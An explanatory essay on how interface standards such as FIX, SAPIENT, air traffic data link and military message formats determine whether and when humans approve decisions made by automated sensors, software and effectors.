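# How interface standards between autonomous components allocate decisions to humans

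## How can a message format decide who decides?

Components that work together, such as sensors, vehicles, weapons and programs, often come from different makers. A warehouse may connect one company's cameras to another company's alarm software. An AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps, may call tools its developer has never seen. Before components can work together, their makers need an interface standard, which is a published agreement on which messages the components may exchange, what the messages contain and in what order they come. Each message consists of fields, which are named items of information such as a time, a price or a confidence value.

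An interface standard consists mostly of details such as number formats and error codes, but these details also affect which judgments people get to make. A person can judge only what a message brings to them, and can stop a process only if it has a place to stop. Decision authority is the standing to settle a question so that the system acts on the answer. Standards rarely assign it outright. It usually follows from the message's fields, which of them are compulsory, and the rules for missing ones. This is true of SAPIENT, a British standard for networks of sensors, and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which AI applications reach tools and data. A much smaller example, from stock trading, fits in a single character.

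### The handling instruction in a stock order

In 1992 a group of investment institutions and brokers began work on the Financial Information eXchange protocol (FIX), partly to cut down on telephone calls and scraps of paper, according to FIX Trading Community (2023), the body that maintains it. An institution that wants to buy shares sends its broker a "new order" message. Every field in the message has a number, or tag. Tag 54 holds the side (buy or sell), tag 38 the quantity, and tag 21 the handling instruction, which tells the broker how to treat the order on its trading floor. OnixS's *FIX 4.4 : HandlInst &lt;21&gt; field*, a page in a software company's FIX dictionary, lists three values:

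- 1: automated execution, private, with no intervention by the broker
- 2: automated execution, public, with intervention by the broker allowed
- 3: manual order, best execution

In the FIX forum thread *tag 21 (HandInst)*, Brian Gay explains that a customer sends 1 for private, automated execution, or 3 to have the order stop at the broker's desk, where a trader works it by hand. The customer's choice between these values therefore determines whether a human trader handles the order before it trades.

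Value 2 is less clear. Gay took it to mean that the customer has no strong preference and the broker is free to use a trader, a machine or both. In another thread, *tag 21, difference?*, Herby Raynaud described an order that goes straight to the exchange whenever possible, unless something is wrong with it. A person would then see only the exceptions, and somebody's software would have to define what counts as one. Under both readings, a customer who sends 2 lets someone else decide whether a person should look at the order.

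The handling instruction, tag 21, may also be absent. OnixS lists it as required in version 4.2 of FIX, but OnixS's *FIX 4.4 : New Order Single &lt;D&gt; message* lists it as optional. It is still optional in FIX Trading Community's *Trade Appendix*. The same table includes a default, a rule for what happens when a field is left out or nobody answers, for another optional field, the time an order stays in force. An order without that field is good for the day. The table gives no default for tag 21, although FIX Trading Community's guidance is that systems should be able to run on the required fields alone. It is therefore up to the broker and the customer to decide what the broker's software does with an order that lacks a handling instruction.

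Exchanges have narrowed the choice further. Nasdaq's *INET FIX Interface Specification* (2026) makes the field (tag 21) compulsory and permits only the value 1, so every customer must formally ask for no human intervention. Cboe's *New Order Single Message Fields*, which refers to FIX 4.2, has no row for tag 21. Cboe probably omits it because, as a contributor to the forum thread *Low-touch (execution only) orders* wrote, the field suits exchanges with a trading floor, and an electronic exchange with a central matching engine hardly needs it. InfoReach lists the field as dating from FIX 2.7, and many of the trading floors it was written for have since closed.

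The character does not determine by itself how an order is handled. In the thread *Handling Instructions*, one user asked whether the tag changes the handling or is only a notation. Jim Northey replied that the specification leaves room for the two parties to agree on its use. A 3 in the field is a request for a trader's attention, and whether a trader gives it depends on the broker's software and on what the broker has promised. Nasdaq's system ignores any tag it does not support and accepts the rest of the order, so a customer who put an instruction in such a tag would get no rejection to warn them that it had no effect.

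### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

FIX uses a Y or an N to mark whether a field is required. Standards for internet software, including MCP, mostly state their rules in sentences and use capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) provides the usual definitions. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional.

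SHOULD lets each maker judge its own reason for an exception. Suppose a standard for alarm systems says, "The software SHOULD ask an operator before it locks a gate." One maker builds the question in. Another finds that customers dislike the delay, thinks it over and leaves the question out. Both products comply. Bradner's definition does not oblige the second maker to publish its reason or tell the buyer. A conformance test, which checks that a product sends and accepts messages as the standard requires, would have no grounds to fail the second product. In effect, the standard leaves the decision about human approval to an engineer at each company.

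There are still good reasons to write SHOULD instead of MUST. Some sites have no operator at night, so a MUST would keep the product out of them or encourage makers to ignore the rule. Bradner also advised using such imperatives only where components could not otherwise work together or where behaviour could do harm. Two components rarely need to ask a person first in order to exchange messages, so a MUST has to be justified by harm, and people writing a general-purpose standard often cannot know what harm a given installation could do.

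### Four ways to allocate a decision

In an invented example, a camera on a warehouse fence analyses its own pictures and sends the message "person, 0.8". The camera is an edge node because it reports a conclusion instead of raw data. Its message goes to a fusion node, which combines reports from several edge nodes, gives them tasks and decides what to show the operator, a guard at a screen. A gate that can lock itself is an effector, a component that acts on the world. A standard can divide decisions among the guard and these components by specifying what messages contain, who receives them, how long to wait for a reply and what happens if none comes.

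The camera's software may have computed more than it sent: 0.8 for a person, 0.15 for a deer, and a picture in which the guard would have recognised the gardener. If the standard has only one field for the class and one for the confidence, the guard receives neither the deer score nor the picture. The guard can still decide what to do about a person at the fence, but the software has already decided that it is a person. It has also decided which detections were too weak to report, and those never appear on the guard's screen. Such messages are largely meant to drop information, because a guard watching forty live video feeds would miss more than one reading a short list, but the guard cannot check what was dropped.

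The field accepts the same number from two makers even if they mean different things by it. One maker's 0.8 may mean that eight in ten such detections turn out to be people, while another's is a raw score with no such meaning. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 protocols for AI agents. Most handle delivery and message structure well but offer little for clarifying a request or verifying that both sides understand it alike. In their example, an instruction to book a flight to Springfield arrives intact, but the receiving agent has no built-in way to ask which Springfield. Developers then deal with the ambiguity in prompts and custom code, outside the standard.

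A message format can affect who decides by specifying who receives a message and who may reply to it. If a camera sends "Person, 0.8" to the fusion node, the guard hears of it only if the fusion node passes it on. The standard might also define a reply, "confirmed". If any component may send that reply, a second camera can confirm the detection without involving the guard. Allowing only an operator to send it reserves the decision for a person, provided that the receiving component can verify who sent the reply.

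FIX is unusually direct about who decides. A party may reject a report of a trade it does not recognise, and FIX Trading Community (2023) states that this decision lies with the party receiving the message. But a party in FIX is a firm, and either a clerk or a program may do the rejecting. Similarly, the field for the time of an order records when "the trader, trading system, or intermediary" released it, without showing whether a person did so. A standard can therefore specify precisely which organisation decides without specifying whether a human does.

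A standard can require a component to wait for a person's decision before it acts. In one design, the gate locks as soon as the fusion node forwards "person, 0.8", and the guard gets a notice. In another, the standard defines a state called "awaiting approval", and the gate may not leave that state until a reply arrives. The guard sees the same words on the same screen in both designs, but makes a judgment before the gate locks only in the second. If the standard has no such state, a maker can still add a pause, but components from other makers will not recognise it and may treat it as a fault.

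If the guard is away and doesn't answer a request within thirty seconds, the gate could lock, stay open, repeat the request or forward it to a supervisor. Whoever wrote the default made that decision in advance. The same applies to missing fields. If the camera leaves out its confidence value, a fusion node might treat the report as certain, worthless or faulty. Where the standard has no rule, each maker supplies its own, so two compliant fusion nodes can respond to the same message in opposite ways.

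These settings depend on one another. If a compulsory wait is followed by "lock after thirty seconds", the guard can veto the lock only within that time. If it is followed by "stay open", the gate locks only when the guard approves, but an intruder can enter while the guard is away. Staying open is plainly the safer default for a gate in front of a fire exit, but probably not for one in front of explosives.

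### Levels, stages and loops

Engineers had a vocabulary for sharing work between people and machines well before these standards existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and manipulators, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation. In its best-known form, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

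Several of these steps correspond to the settings described above. If the person doesn't answer, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. Levels 7 to 9 differ in whether the person receives a message about an action already taken.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then be highly automated in analysis but leave the choice of action to a person. The paper also stresses that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which is one reason to choose the level at each stage carefully.

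Policy debates more often use a shorter vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" if the system waits for their decision before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. The gate that locks after thirty seconds fits neither term well. The guard seems to be in the loop while at the desk, but is at best on the loop during the tea break. Being on the loop also depends on how fast an intervention takes effect. FIX has an order status called "pending cancel", which confirms only that the broker has received a request to cancel. The specification includes a warning in capital letters that the order has not been cancelled.

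All these terms become misleading when people apply them to a whole system built from separate components. The warehouse example shows this with invented numbers. In one night the camera detects 1,000 moving shapes and discards 900 because they score below 0.5. The fusion node receives the other 100, rules out 90 as staff or duplicates of radar reports, and shows the guard 10. For each of those 10, the gate closes only if the guard approves. A brochure could honestly call this level 5, with a human in the loop, but that description applies to the gate. Two programs from different companies dismissed the other 990 shapes before the guard could see them.

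The US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors standard, in *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. No guard ever examined 1,000 moving shapes in a night, so on a strict reading the camera is not automating anything when it discards them.

Rating each stage separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed, is a clear improvement because it would show that a highly automated analysis precedes a human choice. But it still gives one rating to a stage that the camera and the fusion node share, each under its own maker's rules. Those rules can change without any change to the interface. If the camera's maker raises the reporting threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 in a software update, the camera's messages will still conform to the standard and the gate will still wait for approval, but the guard will not be told about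 a person detected at 0.8.

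## What does a sensor-fusion standard let the operator see?

In SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), the British standard for networks of sensors and effectors, the fusion node can also change a sensor's reporting threshold while the system is running, so a camera can report more or fewer detections without a software update. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, developed SAPIENT for jobs such as guarding bases and watching large areas. The ministry has since made it the standard for its counter-drone technology, according to the government's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*.

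*SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) defines the messages in 73 pages and is free to read. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a more formal text, BSI Flex 335, in July 2023. Version 2.0, published on 31 March 2024, added hierarchies of networks, sensors on moving platforms, and lists of object types that a system can define while it runs (*New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard*, 2024). No later version seems to exist. Mann's *sapient-rs*, a software package for developers, supports only versions 1.0 and 2.0.

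Version 2.0 is 116 pages long in BSI (2024)'s listing, much longer than the 2023 document, so individual clauses may have changed. BSI still lists the same principles: less work for operators, more autonomy in decisions and in managing sensors, lower bandwidth, and one interface for all types of sensor. Dstl's notes to the message files for version 1.0 describe the same division of labour between edge nodes and fusion nodes as the 2023 document.

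The 2023 document also changed the message format. Earlier versions used XML, a text format that people can read. After trials at a NATO exercise, the standard switched to Protobuf, a binary format from Google that makes messages about 60% smaller. People need software to read binary messages, but this is a fairly small obstacle for a reviewer. All messages pass through middleware, software that carries them between components and stores them. Dstl's published middleware, described in *Apex SAPIENT Middleware*, keeps an archive that people can review and replay. What the operator can learn depends much more on the content of the messages than on their format.

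### Registration, status and detection

A node first sends a registration message listing its type, its operating modes, the objects it can detect, the errors to expect and the tasks it will accept. The types include radar, camera, jammer and "kinetic", for which the document's example is a missile. Another type, "human", is for a person acting as part of the system, who would presumably report to the fusion node and receive tasks from it, as other nodes do.

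By this point the node's maker has already chosen which classes of object the node can recognise, and whether it reports a confidence for every class or only for the most likely one. In the second case, the warehouse camera does not send its score for a deer. The maker has also declared which mode changes need permission. The middleware then accepts or rejects the registration. Under version 2.0 the fusion node may send the acknowledgement instead, as a setting in Dstl's middleware shows.

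Marshall and colleagues include a sample registration for a camera that recognises humans, reports only the most likely class, and has a false-alarm rate of one per second. The rate is probably a placeholder. Taken literally, it would mean 86,400 false alarms a day, which no operator could handle unless they were filtered first.

After registration, the node sends status reports, with a recommended minimum of one a minute. Each report gives the node's own assessment of its condition as working, degraded, faulty, tampered with or about to disconnect. It can also include the node's field of view, any areas hidden behind obstacles, and the weather. If no report arrives within the interval the node declared, the fusion node may treat that node as failed or out of contact.

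Status reports therefore let the fusion node distinguish a lack of activity from a broken camera. They help less when a camera works but its detection threshold is too strict. A node may report its probability of detection and its false-alarm rate, but the document's list of typical status items doesn't include a count of the detections a node withheld. The list is open-ended, so a manufacturer could add one.

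A sensor's conclusions are sent in a detection report. Marshall and colleagues want SAPIENT to work at the "information level" instead of continually streaming raw data, though a sensor can stream when needed. Apart from the time and the sender, which head every message, a detection report must contain only an identifier for the report, an identifier for the object, and a location. Confidence, class, behaviour and links to images are optional, so a compliant report can put an object on the map without indicating what it is or how certain the detection is.

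An operator may need a picture to respond properly to an alert, so the standard lets a sensor supply the address of an image file. Whether there is an image at that address depends on the sensor.

Some missing fields have defaults. If a report gives no altitude, the receiver assumes the object is on the ground. That is sensible for a camera monitoring a fence, but it means a counter-drone system treats a drone of unknown height as being on the ground.

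SAPIENT defines confidence, which the warehouse example did not. It is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the sensor has detected a real object. A 0.8 should therefore mean the same thing on two makers' sensors, but confirming this requires testing them against known events. The checks Dstl lists for its middleware cover compulsory fields, identifier formats and plausible timestamps, so a sensor could pass them all even if only half the detections it rated 0.8 were real.

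### Alerts and requests for permission

The fusion node reads the stored detections, combines them into tracks and, according to the 2023 document, "performs processing to determine whether to raise an alert to an operator". The document deliberately sets no rule for when to raise one. The standard covers what components exchange and leaves their inner workings to the companies that make them, several of which helped write it. Two compliant fusion nodes could therefore receive identical reports and alert the operator to different things.

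An alert can have a description, a location, a priority, a confidence and a list of the detections behind it. Only its identifier is required. The "warning" alert type marks something that "may need a human to review it". The operator can reply if the system's designers have provided for that.

An edge node can bypass the fusion node and send extra information directly to the display. The display can also query the database for both the sensors' own reports and the fusion node's output. An operator with a suitable display could therefore look up a detection that the fusion node ignored, but not one that the sensor itself discarded, because the network has no record of it.

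The middleware can also remove detections. Dstl's version has a setting that ignores any detection below a chosen confidence, with 0.5 given as the example. Its developers added the setting for a particular trial, and it is off in the sample configuration. A separate switch determines whether the database keeps the ignored detections. With the filter on and storage off, a detection below the threshold would be neither passed on nor stored, even though a sensor had reported it.

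SAPIENT also has a procedure for asking permission. Suppose a scanning sensor is about to start a detailed three-dimensional scan, and its registration marks that mode as needing permission. The sensor sends an alert with the description "Requesting Scan3D", and the fusion node acknowledges or rejects it. A rejection can include an instruction to try again, for example in ten seconds. If the rejection includes no reason, the sensor should not repeat the request.

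The standard contains a request for permission, but the request goes to software. A fusion node could pass it to an operator and wait, but the sensor would receive the same reply either way, because the reply has no field for whether a person made the decision. The 2023 document also sets no time limit for the reply and no default if no reply comes, although it specifies that a node should reconnect and try again if its registration goes unanswered for thirty seconds.

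### Tasks, thresholds and effectors

The fusion node directs other nodes with task messages. It can have a camera look at a location, take a snapshot, concentrate on one region or ignore another. Marshall and colleagues expect the fusion node to generate most tasks autonomously. The receiving node must acknowledge a task, but it can reject the task with a reason. It also determines details such as how far to zoom in.

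The threshold commands follow the same pattern. A fusion node can request a low, medium or high detection threshold, a step up or down, or a return to the sensor's automatic setting. The authors do not expect it to adjust the sensor's internal settings directly. Similar commands change how often the sensor reports and how readily it classifies what it detects. A fusion node might compare two sensors with overlapping views, find that one gives far more false alarms, and request a higher detection threshold from that one.

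The document's second reason for these commands is processing load. If a fusion node receives more data than it can process in real time, it can use the threshold and reporting-rate commands to reduce the flow. A shortage of computing power could then determine which detections reach the operator. The middleware stores the command along with all other messages, but the document does not require the display to show the operator that a threshold has changed.

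Effectors receive the same kind of message as sensors. "Start" tells a sensor to resume sending detections and an effector node to start its effector, which may be a jammer. "Arm" tells an effector node to make the effector ready for action. One sentence in the document allows an operator to overrule the fusion node from the display, for example when a task involves an effector and "a man-in-the-loop may be necessary".

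This sentence requires very little. It describes a route for an operator's instruction to reach a node and leaves others to decide when a human is necessary. An override puts the operator on the loop at best, because an effector does not have to wait for anyone. A node can report that it has accepted, rejected, completed or failed a task, but not that it is awaiting approval, and the task message has no field for the person who authorised the task.

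A SAPIENT system can still require human approval before it jams a drone. The ministry can demand approval through its contracts and its orders to operators, and a maker can build a pause into the fusion node. But SAPIENT's main selling point is that customers can replace components freely. If a customer replaces a fusion node that waits for approval with one that does not, the jammer will accept tasks from the new node as before, and every message will still conform to the standard.

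### When two sensors must agree

This is a hypothetical example of how a fusion node can change what the operator sees. A site has 1,000 events a day, of which 10 are real intrusions and 990 have harmless causes such as foxes and shadows. A sensor reports 90% of the real intrusions and 5% of the other events. By itself, it produces 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false ones a day, so roughly one alert in six or seven is real.

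A second sensor with the same error rates would allow the fusion node to alert the operator only if both sensors report the event. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, giving 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 true alerts and 990 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.475 false ones. About three in four alerts are then real. Requiring both reports cuts false alerts by 95% but raises the number of real events without an alert from 1 to 1.9.

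The operator gets no alert for 1.9 real intrusions a day, 0.9 more than a single sensor would miss. The database holds a report from one sensor for 1.8 of these and no report for the other 0.1. But it also holds single-sensor reports for 94 false events, so a person going through all the single-sensor reports would find about one real intrusion in every 53. It is reasonable for the fusion node to ignore these reports, despite the extra missed intrusions.

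Independence is a strong assumption, because two cameras of the same model may both mistake the same fox for a crawling man, and fog can blind both at once. The correlation coefficient ρ measures how much their errors coincide, with 0 for no correlation and 1 for identical errors. If each sensor reports an event with probability *p*, both report it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). If ρ is 0.3 for both real and false events, false alerts rise from about 2.5 to 16.6 a day.

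| When the operator gets an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Real events on record without an alert | Real events with no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports | 9 | 49.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Either of two sensors reports, independent errors | 9.9 | 96.53 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both report, independent errors | 8.1 | 2.48 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Both report, ρ = 0.3 | 8.37 | 16.58 | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Both report, identical errors | 9 | 49.5 | 0 | 1 |

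True alerts stay between 8 and 9 however the sensors' errors are correlated, but false alerts can range from 0 to 49.5. As the errors become more alike, fewer real events go without an alert, but more of the events without one were missed by both sensors and left no report for a later investigation to find.

Combining different types of sensor should help, because what causes an error in a camera may not cause one in a radar. The government's *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* makes this argument for fusion and acknowledges that AI in the sensors can produce false alarms and errors. But each registration describes only one node's errors and has no standard field for how they correlate with another node's, so the maker of the fusion node has to guess the correlation or measure it on site.

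Threshold commands can make the display look even better. Suppose the fusion node raises both sensors' thresholds, so that each now reports 80% of real events and 1% of the others. If their errors are independent and both sensors must agree, the operator gets 6.4 true alerts a day and 0.1 false ones. More than 98% of alerts are real, so an operator who judges the system by its alerts would have good reason to trust it. But 3.6 of the 10 daily intrusions produce no alert, compared with 1 for the original single sensor.

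### Fatigue, bandwidth and speed

There is still a good case for filtering. The usual alternative is to send raw video and radar plots to a control room. BSI (2023) points out that an operator there has to interpret them and also direct the sensors, for example by moving a remote camera for a better angle. People do this poorly over long periods. *From UK prototype to Nato standard*, an article in the drone trade publication sUAS News, reports that psychological studies have repeatedly found that vigilance declines after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, and that operators then detect suspicious events more slowly and less often. The article doesn't name the studies, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

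This decline matters because the invented sensor's 90% should be compared with a tired person's detection rate, not with perfect attention. An operator may well miss more than the 1.9 intrusions a day that the two-sensor rule raises no alert for. Someone would have to measure both at the same site to know.

How much filtering an operator needs also depends on how many sites they watch. One site with one sensor gives 58.5 alerts a day, or one about every 25 minutes, which a person could probably check. Ten such sites give an alert every two and a half minutes. Requiring two independent sensors to agree at each site lengthens that to nearly 14 minutes. A rule that discards useful information at a single warehouse could therefore make the job possible in a regional control room, where a person facing constant alerts might stop reading them properly.

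A more straightforward benefit is that a short report of a track and a class uses far less bandwidth than video, which matters because military networks may be weak or under electronic attack. This is a reason to send conclusions first, but less of a reason to leave out an image once a detection matters, and SAPIENT allows images on request.

The government's guidance also says that the need for a rapid response rules out manual analysis. Dstl's *Plug and play autonomous sensors* reports an early demonstration in which the system cued sensors, combined their information, assigned tasks, handed targets from one sensor to another and compensated for compromised sensors, all without human control. The argument from speed is persuasive for pointing cameras, because a camera that turns towards a fox wastes only a few seconds. It is weaker for starting an effector automatically, because jamming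 the wrong aircraft could do much more harm, but the standard uses the same task message for both.

sUAS News describes a later trial in which attackers approached a site from several sides and tampered with sensors to open a gap along the fence. The fusion node followed the intruders and sent other cameras and radars to cover the gap. An operator watching separate screens could easily have missed one side of such an attack. The article gives no figures for missed events or false alarms, though, so it cannot show what the filtering cost.

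The NATO exercises of 2021 to 2023 mainly tested whether components could connect. sUAS News reports more than 70 connections between sensors and command systems across the exercises, involving over 57 companies from 18 countries. In one exercise, 31 sensor nodes connected to 13 fusion nodes. These results are impressive for an interface standard, but they don't measure how well operators understood what was happening.

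The British government's *SAPIENT autonomous sensor system* (2024) described SAPIENT as under evaluation as a potential NATO standard for counter-drone systems. According to current guidance, NATO will adopt it as the basis of a standard recommendation, which is voluntary for member states. sUAS News had written of a standardisation agreement, which is a stronger commitment.

Wider use will probably bring larger networks, which version 2.0 supports by letting one SAPIENT system report to another above it. In the sample settings of Dstl's middleware, the upper system receives only high-level messages unless someone turns on forwarding for all messages. With those settings unchanged, an operator at the upper level would see the results a lower fusion node had produced from data the sensors had already processed, while the single-sensor reports would stay in the lower system's database.

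## How do command links and vehicle-control standards mark a human decision?

When a SAPIENT node accepts a task, its reply does not show whether a person or a program agreed to it. Air traffic controllers need that information because a controller who sends a written instruction to an aircraft has to know whether the pilots will follow it, not just that the aircraft's radio received it. The same applies to military command links. With uncrewed vehicles, it must also be clear who may give orders, because several control stations may be in range of one vehicle.

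### Receipts and replies in air traffic control

Controllers and pilots exchange written messages through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). Most messages are standard phrases with blanks for an altitude, a place or a speed. The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, part of the US rules for controllers, lists the valid replies to each phrase. A crew told to climb can reply WILCO, which means it understands and will comply, or UNABLE, and either reply closes the exchange. STANDBY means an answer will follow shortly, so the instruction stays open.

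Receipts come from equipment and prove less. The *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* (2013), guidance from regional groups of the International Civil Aviation Organization, describes two networks. On the older one, ACARS, a control centre can get a "message assurance" that its instruction has reached the aircraft, but this does not show that the crew can see the instruction on a display. A missing assurance does not prove that the instruction failed to arrive, because the assurance may have been lost on the way back.

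An aircraft sending a message to the ground gets even less confirmation. It receives an acknowledgement once the message reaches the company that runs the network, whether or not the control centre ever receives it. Partly for this reason, control centres do not rely solely on an aircraft's automatic reports that it has strayed sideways from its route.

On the newer network, ATN, the sender can request a "logical acknowledgement", which shows that the message is available for display at the other end. A controller who receives one knows that the crew could read the message, but not whether they did. A field in each message turns the request on or off, and a control centre can switch these acknowledgements off for a whole connection.

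| Reply to a controller's message | Where it comes from | What the controller can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Message assurance | The older network | The message reached the aircraft |
| Logical acknowledgement | The aircraft's system | The message is available for display |
| ROGER | The crew | The crew received the message |
| STANDBY | The crew | An answer will follow |
| WILCO | The crew | The crew understands and will comply |
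| UNABLE | The crew | The crew cannot comply |
| NOT CURRENT DATA AUTHORITY | The aircraft's system | The aircraft is not taking messages from this facility |

US controllers need a pilot's agreement before they assign a speed to an aircraft at or above about 39,000 feet, and under the FAA order, a WILCO reply counts as that agreement. This is reasonable as long as a crew member selects the reply. But a cockpit program that answered WILCO by itself would send the same message, and the controller couldn't tell the difference from the text.

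The valid replies can also leave out an answer that someone wants to give. Aircraft on the older system cannot send UNABLE in response to messages that call for a ROGER, so a crew that objects must tell the controller another way. Other messages allow none of the usual replies, and the system counts them as closed even when the controller needs an answer. One of these asks a crew to confirm its assigned altitude. To make up for this, the controller sees a warning if the confirmation does not arrive in time and must then check the altitude by voice.

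Aircraft automatically send some messages that appear to report a crew's decision. The *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* gives two purposes for a logon request, which are to identify the aircraft and its equipment and to notify the control centre that the crew intends to use the data link. The crew types in the first logon of a flight, but when one centre later tells the aircraft to contact the next, the aircraft sends a new logon request "without flight crew input". On some aircraft, the message reporting the outcome to the first centre indicates success even if the second centre rejected the logon.

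Automating the logon is sensible, since a crew crossing several regions would gain little from typing the same details each time. An automatic logon identifies the aircraft as well as a typed one does, but it is much weaker evidence of what the crew intends.

### Military replies

US forces use a family of messages called the Variable Message Format (VMF) for artillery, close air support and other tasks. Each message has a header defined in a separate standard, MIL-STD-2045-47001. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a guide for military users, explains that the header carries "will comply" and "cannot comply" replies. The receiving system itself produces two other replies, a machine receipt and "cannot process".

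The header also has separate fields for requesting a machine acknowledgement, an operator acknowledgement and an operator reply. A headquarters can therefore request proof of delivery from every unit, and a person's answer only when it needs one. These fields are more explicit than anything in SAPIENT.

"Cannot process" and "cannot comply" call for different responses from the sender. Suppose a headquarters asks an artillery battery to fire. If the battery's software cannot decode the request, the headquarters should correct it or send it again. If the battery has run out of ammunition, the headquarters needs another battery. If the standard had only a single "rejected" reply, the headquarters would have to guess which of these to do.

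A standard can include a field for an answer without every system using it. Department of Defense (2005) describes an earlier edition of the header standard as mandatory, with optional design objectives; the latest edition is MIL-STD-2045-47001E (GlobalSpec, 2021). Northrop Grumman explains that some fields in VMF messages are optional, meaning that a system need not be able to send them or process them when they arrive. If a future message used such a field to name the person who approved a mission, a compliant receiver could ignore it.

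The only messages that every VMF system must be able to send and receive are free text, queries about units and position reports. Close air support adds ten messages, including a request for an attack, an acceptance, a rejection and a briefing for the aircrew. The stated purpose of the acceptance message is to inform command agencies that a request "has been accepted". That purpose does not include identifying who accepted it, although a unit's procedures may well make that clear.

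Link 16 is the main data link between NATO aircraft, ships and ground units. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), an unclassified US military manual, lists messages named "command", "mission assignment", "hand over" and "controlling unit change". It divides participating platforms, such as ships and fighters, into those that can direct others and those with little or no ability to do so. This division does not identify who on a ship may give an order.

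The list includes an "acknowledgment" among the network management messages, but its contents are not public because the full message standard, MIL-STD-6016, is restricted. *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016* (2026), an unofficial reconstruction from open sources, covers 78 message types but gives only the names of 71. It describes the acknowledgment as covering received messages, which suggests that a machine sends it automatically, but a name and a short description are not enough to confirm this. Outsiders also cannot use the reconstruction to check which replies to a mission assignment require an operator.

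The civil link is the best public guide to how such replies work, but the comparison is limited because an airline crew normally has time to read and discuss an instruction. A fighter pilot or an air-defence crew may have only seconds, which could make a standard reply from software much more attractive to a designer.

### Where a report came from and who approved it

Cursor on Target is a US military message format for reporting what something is, where it is and when the report applies. Every report has a "how" field, which records how the sender obtained the position. Codes beginning with "h" stand for a human source and codes beginning with "m" for a machine. For example, "h-e" marks a position estimated by a person, and "m-g" marks one from a GPS receiver.

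The field helps a receiver judge likely errors. A GPS position should usually be more accurate than a soldier's estimate of how far away a truck is, so software that combines both can give the GPS position more weight. Here, a human source lowers confidence in the location, even though the soldier may be much better at recognising the truck.

The "how" field records the origin of a position, not approval of an action. A soldier who reports a truck has not necessarily decided that anyone should attack it. If an officer approves an attack at a position that a radar produced, the original report still has a machine code. The field also doesn't show whether an officer checked a radar report before forwarding it unchanged.

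Information about whether data came from a person or a machine can also be lost in translation between formats. Ultra's *ADSI Tactical Data Link and Radar Format Library* lists Cursor on Target, Link 16, VMF and the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) among the formats that one product supports. A translator between such formats can preserve this information only if the destination format has a field for it and the translator's maker has mapped the source field to it. Otherwise a person's estimate and a GPS reading can look the same to the recipient.

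UCI is the US Air Force's interface for giving uncrewed aircraft mission-level tasks. A commander might ask for a search of an area, and the aircraft's software would work out the route and sensor settings. One person can therefore direct several aircraft, but each approval covers more choices, many of which come later. A commander who approves a search at nine o'clock has not seen the vehicle that the aircraft finds at half past nine. If the commander wants to decide what happens to that vehicle, the aircraft must send another message requesting a decision, and a rule must make it wait for the answer.

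A unit can set its own software to pause for human review without changing the messages. The US Army's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System lets operators set intervention rules, which stop chosen fire missions for review while others continue automatically. Two units with the same software can therefore review different missions. The battery receives a fire order in the same format whether or not someone reviewed the mission.

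Local settings let a commander ask to see every mission near a town while routine missions elsewhere go ahead, which a worldwide standard could hardly specify. But a partner who knows only the message standard cannot tell which missions a person reviewed.

### Who may control a vehicle

STANAG 4586 is the NATO standard for control stations for uncrewed aircraft. NATO gives the sharing of assets as one way in which it should make forces more flexible, for instance by letting one country's station use another's aircraft. The standard describes how much a station may do with five levels of interoperability:

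- Level 1: receive the aircraft's data indirectly, through another system
- Level 2: receive the data directly from the aircraft
- Level 3: control and monitor the payload, such as a camera
- Level 4: control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery
- Level 5: control and monitor the aircraft, including launch and recovery

These levels measure how much control a station has over the aircraft. They are easy to confuse with Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation, which describe how tasks are divided between a person and a computer. A level 5 station has the widest control, but the person in it might steer by hand or press "start" and let software manage the flight from take-off to landing. Moving from level 3 to level 5 gives the station more authority, but the person there doesn't necessarily make more decisions.

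The levels allow a useful division of work. An army unit could hold level 3 and point the camera while an air force crew holds level 4 and flies the aircraft. The army unit then decides what to look at, limited by where the air force crew flies.

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), which the engineering society SAE International publishes, uses a numerical authority code to determine which component gets control. A component that wants control sends a request with its code. If no other component has control and the code is high enough, the vehicle's component confirms the request. A requester with a higher code can also take control from the current controller, which then gets a message that it has lost control.

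An integrator might give the operator's station a code of 100 and the supervisor's 200, so that the supervisor can always take over quickly, without discussion, in an emergency. But the codes rank components, including software, so whoever assigns them also decides whether people outrank software. If the integrator gives an automatic route planner a code of 200, the planner can take control from the operator by the same procedure.

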